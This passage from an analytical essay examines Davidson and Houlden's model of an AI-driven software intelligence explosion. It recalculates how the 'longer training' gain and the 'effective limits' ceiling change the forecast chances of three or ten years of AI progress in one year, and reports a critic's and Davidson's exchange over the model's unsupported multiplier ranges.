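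Longer training accounts for 5 of the 14 OOMs at the top of the forecast's range and 1 of the 4 at the bottom. If the seven gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range of OOMs, longer training also accounts for two thirds of the variance of the total.

Without it, the other six add up to between 3 and 9 OOMs. What that does to the published range of 4 to 10 depends on what the cut was for. If Davidson and Houlden simply refused to believe anything above 10, a total of 9 needs no cut, and the top drops by only 1 OOM. If they were discounting the whole list for double counting, the same discount takes 9 down to about 6.4. The harshest treatment subtracts all 5 OOMs from the published top of 10, which assumes that the cut fell entirely on the other six gains. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives the distance that the simulation uses:

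| Treatment of longer training | Human learning to the limits (OOMs) | ASARA to the limits (OOMs) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included, as published | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Removed, with a flat cap of 10 | 3 to 9 | 5 to 15 | 10 |
| Removed, with a proportional discount | 3 to 6.4 | 5 to 12.4 | 8.7 |
| Subtracted in full from the published range | 3 to 5 | 5 to 11 | 8 |

Davidson and Houlden do not settle which treatment is right. They mention both that the total is implausibly high and that it may involve double counting, and these concerns support different rows of the table.

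### The simulation in four lines

Davidson has defended the model against the charge of being over-elaborate by pointing out that it comes to four lines of code. Each pass through the lines covers one doubling of software:

software after the doubling = 2 × software before it

time after the doubling = time before it + current doubling time

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

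next r = current r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings from ASARA to the ceiling)

Here r is the returns to software research, p is the benefit of extra parallel labour, and the ceiling is the effective limit on software. The third line speeds up progress while r is above 1 and slows it down once r is below 1. The fourth line brings r down to zero at the ceiling.

Progress therefore stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the headroom, where r₀ is the starting value of r. At Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2, that fraction is one sixth, so progress speeds up for about 1.8 OOMs if the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, or about 1.3 if it is 8 OOMs away, and then slows down. At the top of their range, 3.6, acceleration lasts for 72 per cent of the headroom.

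To run the simulation, we also need to convert headroom into doublings of software. Davidson and Houlden treat an OOM of headroom as a year of AI progress at the recent pace, and they assume that each such year contained four doublings of effective compute. But they measure software by how many extra copies of the AI it is worth, and they estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings on that scale. A year of headroom is therefore about eight doublings of software rather than four. This fits their other assumptions that software doubles every three months and supplies half of all progress.

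The four doublings can't be doublings of software. If they were, a ceiling of 16, the highest in the published range, would allow only 64 doublings, or eight years of overall progress, and the simulation could never produce the ten-year results that Davidson and Houlden report. Reading them that way would also greatly exaggerate how much the choice changes the forecast. Three years of progress would take about 10 months with a ceiling of 11 and about 16.5 months with a ceiling of 8, so removing longer training would push the middle case past one year.

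They say effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, which is 3.3 doublings, but the conversion uses four. This also inflates the headroom by a fifth, or about 2 OOMs at the midpoint of 11 OOMs, which is as much as some of the differences between the rows above.

### Three years in one

With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, r starts at 1.2 and p is 0.3. Three years of overall progress, which they compare to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, is 24 doublings of software.

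| Ceiling (OOMs beyond ASARA) | Acceleration ends after (OOMs) | Time for three years of progress (months) | Progress in the first year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 6.2 | unlimited |
| 11 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 8.7 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 3.9 |

Under the harshest treatment, removing longer training entirely adds about three weeks to the middle case. The effect is this small because 24 doublings is far fewer than the 64 or 88 that these ceilings allow, and r is still close to 1 for most of those 24.

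The size of the initial speed-up matters more than the ceiling. In the middle case with a ceiling of 11, ASARA has to make software progress 4.9 times faster at the start for three years of progress to fit into one. With a ceiling of 8, it has to be 5.4 times faster. Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up runs from 2 to 32, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of a large enough speed-up falls from about 68 to 64 per cent with r and p held at their middle values. Their full simulation also varies r and p, but this simpler calculation shows why the dispute is unlikely to change the headline figure of 60 per cent much. A reader who experimented with their online tool similarly found that the ceiling lowers the chance of three years in one by only 5 to 10 per cent compared with having no ceiling.

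The ceiling also has less effect than one might expect on how far the middle case eventually gets. With a ceiling of 11, the doubling time returns to its pre-ASARA value of three months after about 6.1 years' worth of progress. With a ceiling of 8, this happens after about 4.8. So 3 extra OOMs of headroom add about 1.3 OOMs of fast progress, and the simulated lab moves through the rest more slowly than human researchers did before ASARA. All of this follows from the rule that r falls in equal steps. If returns held up until the last OOM, all 3 extra OOMs would be fast progress.

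### Ten years in one

Ten years of overall progress is 80 doublings. If the ceiling is fewer than 10 OOMs away, software can't get that far, whatever the initial speed-up or the value of r.

A ceiling slightly above 10 doesn't help much either. Suppose r starts at 2.4, twice the middle value, and everything else stays the same. The time needed for 80 doublings is about four months with a ceiling of 12 and under six months with a ceiling of 11. With a ceiling of 10.5 it is about two years, because the last few doublings are so close to the limit that r has almost vanished, and the eightieth alone takes nearly a year. (At its fastest, the run with a ceiling of 11 doubles software about every five hours. No lab could retrain its models at that rate, and the paper's variant for retraining slows such runs down.)

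The reader who tried the online tool used it to find out why the published figure is 20 per cent. Without any ceiling, there is about a 60 per cent chance of ten years' progress in one year, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. With r set to the top of its range, the chance is again about 60 per cent, which is the share of the ceiling's range that lies above 10. When the reader kept r constant until software hit the ceiling, the result was 33 per cent, close to 60 per cent of 60 per cent. The gradual decline of r accounts for the drop from 33 to 20 per cent. The reader suggested approximating the published result by assuming that an explosion needs both the ceiling and r to exceed these thresholds by some margin, such as a ceiling of at least 11 and an r of at least 1.5. Davidson said this analysis checked out.

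With that approximation, we can estimate the effect of longer training without rerunning the simulation. Under Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r, the chance that r is at least 1.5 is about 40 per cent.

| Range for the ceiling (OOMs beyond ASARA) | Chance that it is at least 11 | Rough chance of ten years in one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 16, as published | 50% | 20% |
| 5 to 15, flat cap | 40% | 16% |
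| 5 to 12.4, proportional discount | 19% | 8% |
| 5 to 11, subtracted in full | 0% | close to 0% |
| 6 to 22, top raised | 69% | 27% |

These figures are rough, but the last row can be checked. After the reader corrected the sum, Davidson reran the full simulation with the top of the range beyond human learning raised from 10 to 16 OOMs, which is the corrected total of 14 plus 2 more in case some of his upper guesses were too low. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points from a baseline of about 15, and the chance of ten years in four months also rose by about 10 points. The chance of fifteen years in four months went from about zero to about 10 per cent. The approximation gives a rise of 7 points for ten years in one, which is close enough to his result to show the direction and approximate size of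 the effect.

Davidson thought 16 was a reasonable choice but said it seemed too high to him. The Forethought paper still uses 10.

How the cut is treated matters about as much as whether longer training belongs on the list. Removing longer training gives a forecast of 16 per cent with a flat cap and 8 per cent with a proportional discount. Keeping it and dropping the cut altogether would give a range of 6 to 20 and a forecast of about 26 per cent.

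Another of the paper's variants has the same lopsided pattern. It starts the simulation before ASARA, while AI is still gradually taking over research, so there is more software progress ahead. Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs to the headroom and raise the middle value of r from 1.2 to 1.7. The chance of three years of progress in one rises from 56 to 59 per cent, and the chance of ten years in one rises from 17 to 32 per cent. They changed both inputs at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the extra headroom.

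Davidson also doubts the ten-year results for a reason unrelated to the list of multipliers. If r is 4 when ASARA arrives and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away, the simulation keeps r above 1 for more than 11 OOMs. He thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 after a few OOMs, and that the model is too aggressive in such cases. If he is right, a distant ceiling adds less to the forecast than the simulation implies, and so does longer training.

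### Why not three million?

All of these calculations accept the ranges for the other six multipliers, which one critic in the online discussion disputed. Davidson and Houlden estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm would give a gain of 3 to 30 times, while admitting that the size was hard to know. The critic asked why it shouldn't be 300 times, or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The critic raised the same objection to the range for better data, which goes up to 300 times. After reading the paper twice, the critic found no argument that ruled out larger numbers or made them less likely, and worried that the formal presentation would make casual readers think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

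Davidson conceded much of this. He described the item on fundamental improvements as the "and all other possible improvements" part of the estimate and called it especially ungrounded. He added it after a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist, because leaving it out would have biased the result downwards. He said his range was probably too narrow and thought that a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

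He replied that the paper does have some evidence about how big an explosion could be, citing signs that r may already be below 1, the gap between ASARA and human learning, and the fact that ten OOMs is more than many technologies have ever gained. He gave some weight even to the unsupported guesses behind some of the multipliers, because asking people could have turned up no large gains beyond the brain but turned up several. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it estimates and added warnings, including that some gains could plausibly exceed the upper figures given for them.

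The reader who had corrected the sum also doubted that 14 OOMs was as extreme as the paper claimed. The reader cited the cost of transistors, which fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but called the example somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, so the better question was how far a technology can go beyond the brain. He put the brain at about 5e13 FLOP per joule, about 6 OOMs below the physical limit for conventional chips. That gap is less than half of 14 OOMs, but it concerns energy and isn't direct evidence about learning.

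The critic's objection seems right about the top of the range. Longer training is the only one of the seven sources of headroom whose upper figure comes from a published formula. Without it, the range rests on six guesses, three of which the critic or Davidson himself has said could be far too low. Removing longer training for good reasons therefore shows only that one route to a distant ceiling is doubtful. If the figure for better data were 1,000 times too low, correcting it would restore most of the lost headroom.

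Another participant thought the uncertainty undermined the whole exercise, because a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input. Davidson replied that the inputs affect the results in a simple way. On the numbers above, he is right about the three-year result, which depends mainly on r and the initial speed-up and is much the same for any ceiling between 8 and 11. But the ceiling is one of the two inputs that matter most for the ten-year result, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.
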